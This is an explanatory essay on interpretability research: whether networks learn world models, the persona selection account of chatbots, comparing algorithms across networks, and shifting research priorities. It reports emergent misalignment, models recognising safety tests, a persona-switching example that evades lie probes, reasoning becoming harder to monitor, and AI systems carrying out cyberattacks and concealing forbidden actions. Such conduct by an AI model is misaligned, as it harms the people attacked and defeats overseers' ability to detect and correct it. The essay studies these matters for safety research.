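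In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicted planetary orbits well had learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned the law. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They also found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards as alike when the same moves were legal on both.

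These results are compatible with the experiments that edited Othello-GPT's activations. Vafa's tests examine what a network does across many inputs or learns next, while the edits test what it uses during a game. Someone could accept all the evidence and conclude that Othello-GPT tracks a board, that the taxi networks have no coherent map of New York, and that the orbit network has not learned gravity.

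### The persona selection model: behaviour

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a second high-level account in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", and chatbot users mostly interact with this character.

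The account predicts that training a model to give a certain answer to a certain prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This fits *emergent misalignment*, in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. It also fits the finding that the same training did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

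One version of the account treats training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose 1% of plausible characters are malicious. Malicious characters insert a security flaw half the time, and the others do so 5% of the time, through carelessness. After one insecure answer, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

If the user had asked for the flaw, and both kinds of character would comply equally often, the probability would stay at 1%.

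The calculation also shows how the account could be made to fit different results. Even after the update, the Assistant is much more likely to be careless than malicious, so if the trained models had merely become sloppy, someone could have said that the account predicted that. The account does predict more malice than before the training, but how much more depends on guesses about how common each character is. A forecast made before training would therefore be stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards.

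In other behavioural evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained people's love of sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and a red tie. Nobody is likely to have trained a model to say such things, but human characters often say them.

Some behaviour is much less human. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then changed its answer back. Certain strings of near-gibberish make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues think that in such cases the model is still trying to simulate the Assistant but doing it badly, as an author with a poor grasp of physics might write an unconvincing physicist.

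This is plausible, but few behaviours would then count against the account, because human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can be explained as a failed simulation. Marks and colleagues say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message, would count against it. Such text would be hard to recognise from the outputs alone, so evidence from inside models matters.

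### The persona selection model: internals

According to the account, the model uses the same internal representations for the Assistant as for characters in its original training text, and these representations affect what the Assistant does. The account could be right even if no separate part of the network serves as a "persona module".

The evidence for shared representations is fairly good. According to Marks and colleagues, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active as the model became misaligned. Strengthening the feature made the misaligned behaviour worse, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction, the "Assistant Axis", that has helpful professionals near the Assistant's end and was present before the model had any training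 as an assistant.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control traits such as flattery, and loosely compares them to parts of the brain. The comparison suggests that each trait has a separable place in the network (grade 3), but steering doesn't establish that, as Wang and Veitch's edits at random heads showed. The vectors are better evidence that traits have usable representations (grade 2), particularly since training and prompts both shift the model along the same directions.

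One study found that under 1% of the features in the assistant version of a model were new since the original training, many of them related to things like refusing requests. Even a few new features could matter a great deal. Marks and colleagues also warn that features from the original training may be easier to interpret. If so, researchers will find mostly these, and the account will look better supported than it is.

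### How much does the persona explain?

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. In one extreme view, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In the opposite view, it is like a "shoggoth" (an alien creature from horror fiction) that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

A simple mechanism that chooses among characters is a possibility between these two accounts. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, the system misleads people although neither character is lying, so a probe trained on characters who lie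 might not detect this.

One experiment tests whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin. Heads meant Claude would get a probability puzzle, which it tends to prefer, and tails meant it would get a request for help with poisoning a water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the model generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, whereas the model it was trained from usually gave each side about 50%.

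This counts against the view that the trained model is still a neutral predictor of text, but it doesn't settle which alternative is right. The model itself might have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits might have carried over into the model's portrayal of the user. Marks and colleagues accept that either explanation fits.

They expect that a large increase in trial-and-error training could make the account less complete. For example, networks that learned chess and Go this way, with no human games to imitate, pursue goals without simulating anybody. But it seems to them that the account predicted chatbots' behaviour just as well at the end of 2025 as before, even though such training increased greatly that year.

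### Several mechanisms at once

A simple account can be true of one mechanism and still mislead, because networks often run several at once. Claude's two paths for addition are one example, and Othello-GPT's apparent change of method late in the game may be another. Beckmann and Queloz consider this a major difference between language models and people. A model can learn a general principle and keep using memorised cases and crude shortcuts alongside it.

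Models also seem to recall a fact by several understandable paths. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and that most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

Suppose three paths in a network each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, which is 5 higher than the next-highest logit. Removing one path reduces the lead to 3, removing two reduces it to 1, and only removing all three makes the model answer wrongly. A researcher who had studied one path might describe it perfectly, yet wrongly predict that the model would give the wrong answer without it. Another researcher who removed one path at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

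Someone who reads only the weights can make the opposite mistake and take a connection between unrelated features for a mechanism. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that superposition can create strong connections of this kind. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

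A good account of a behaviour specifies how much each mechanism contributes and on which inputs. For example, "Othello-GPT tracks the board until late in the game, and may then rely on shortcuts" is less elegant than "Othello-GPT has a world model", but it predicts the model's behaviour better.

### Do two networks share an interpretation?

If a small network and a large one use the same algorithm, researchers could study the small one and save a great deal of work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it.

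To test whether two networks use the same algorithm, researchers can make variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's. If networks A and B use the same algorithm, a variant of A should be closer by this measure to another variant of A about half the time, and to a variant of B the rest of the time.

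Each round makes one such comparison for A and one for B. If s is the number of comparisons in n rounds in which a network was closer to its own variant, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If 104 of them favour a network's own variant, the score is 0.96, so the networks are hard to tell apart. If 194 do, the score is 0.06.

The formula can give a perfect score of 1 even when the two groups are easy to distinguish. If A's variants are almost identical and B's are scattered widely around them, A could be closer to its own variant every time and B never, which would make s 100 and the score 1. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal this.

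Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method can detect that two algorithms are similar but not identical.

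They then turned to the Mary-and-John task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this is right, researchers could learn how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia does the task by studying the 160-million-parameter version.

However, models in the same family also have similar designs and training text, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Testing two models that share training text but solve the task differently would help. The method also requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so someone must already have found the circuit, even if nobody has interpreted it. Even a high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm, because several incompatible descriptions might fit both networks equally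 well.

### Realists and pragmatists

Realists think a trained network runs a particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand that an explanation match the network stage by stage is realist. The most optimistic recent version of realism is in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on single neurons too early.

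In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata now attributes this to flaws in the network's design and weak tools, while many researchers had attributed it to superposition. Ordinary improvements to the design made 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change to the network's size or training data.

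Two studies from November 2026 support a similar view of language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 made "John" more likely in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. The name fits both the program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

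These results weaken the older argument that single neurons are too muddled to study, but they don't yet give the realists an algorithm. A list of what every neuron does wouldn't show how thousands of them work together or which of their connections matter.

Pragmatists want accounts that help them predict and control models, and care less whether each account is the true one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explain that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That work examined whether the model recognised safety tests as tests, which researchers can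 study without explaining the whole model.

Pragmatists and realists disagree more about when to stop investigating than about particular experiments. Once a steering vector reliably reduces flattery, a pragmatist can use it without studying it further, but a realist will still want to know why it works. That knowledge can also have practical value, because a method nobody understands may fail on untested inputs.

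### The complex-systems critique

A May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers objects bluntly to mechanistic work. It argues that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that scientists understand such systems through large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so a description short enough to hold in one's head must leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases where much of the danger lies. The essay adds that if a short description were enough, engineers could have built a much smaller model.

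The essay also argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a poor record. For example, *saliency maps* are meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but some of them hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random numbers. It recommends starting with patterns across many neurons, such as a direction that represents honesty, and using them to control models.

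The objection about length is strong against the hope for one short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against explanations of single behaviours. Programmers can find and fix a fault in one function without holding the whole of a large program in their heads. The objection about rare cases applies to high-level accounts at least as much as to mechanistic ones, since "the Assistant is honest" leaves out far more than a description of a circuit does.

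The weather comparison supports a different conclusion from the essay's. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because physicists know how molecular motion produces temperature and pressure. Nobody has yet shown that a persona or a world model summarises a network's activations as reliably as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Without such a link, a high-level pattern that holds on familiar inputs may fail on others.

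The record has also improved since the essay appeared. The neuron studies of late 2026 are the kind of result the essay said was missing, although trained classifiers still usually detect harmful text better. Comparison with random weights, the test that exposed flaws in saliency maps, is just as necessary for a direction that supposedly represents honesty.

Other researchers want accounts at several levels, with explicit links between them. He, Achterberg and colleagues, who used the cash register to explain Marr's levels, argue that both brains and artificial networks need such accounts, with different tools for each level. Othello-GPT provides an example of a link. The description "it tracks the board" predicts which moves are legal, the activations represent the board along "mine" and "yours" directions, and edits along those directions change the moves as the description predicts. For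 personas, researchers have linked some traits to directions but have not worked out how the weights turn those directions into behaviour.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its main focus over the past year. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but this had proved difficult. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

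The announcement gives several reasons. One is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out quickly what led to such incidents.

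This is a decision about what to work on. It doesn't show that a complete mechanistic account is impossible or that networks have no definite algorithm, and it doesn't make high-level accounts more accurate. Shone and Dunlap published their neuron studies on another Anthropic research blog ten days earlier, so detailed work on mechanisms continues at the company. But the decision suggests that nobody should rely on a safety plan that needs a complete explanation of a leading model within the next year or two.

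Monitoring a model and investigating an incident call for different standards of explanation. A monitor can be useful if it flags problems often enough, even if its description of the model's reasoning is partly wrong. An investigation needs a more accurate description, because the repair depends on the cause of the incident. For example, if a model hid what it knew about the Olympics by switching from a persona called Alice to one called Bob, training Alice to be more honest would not help.
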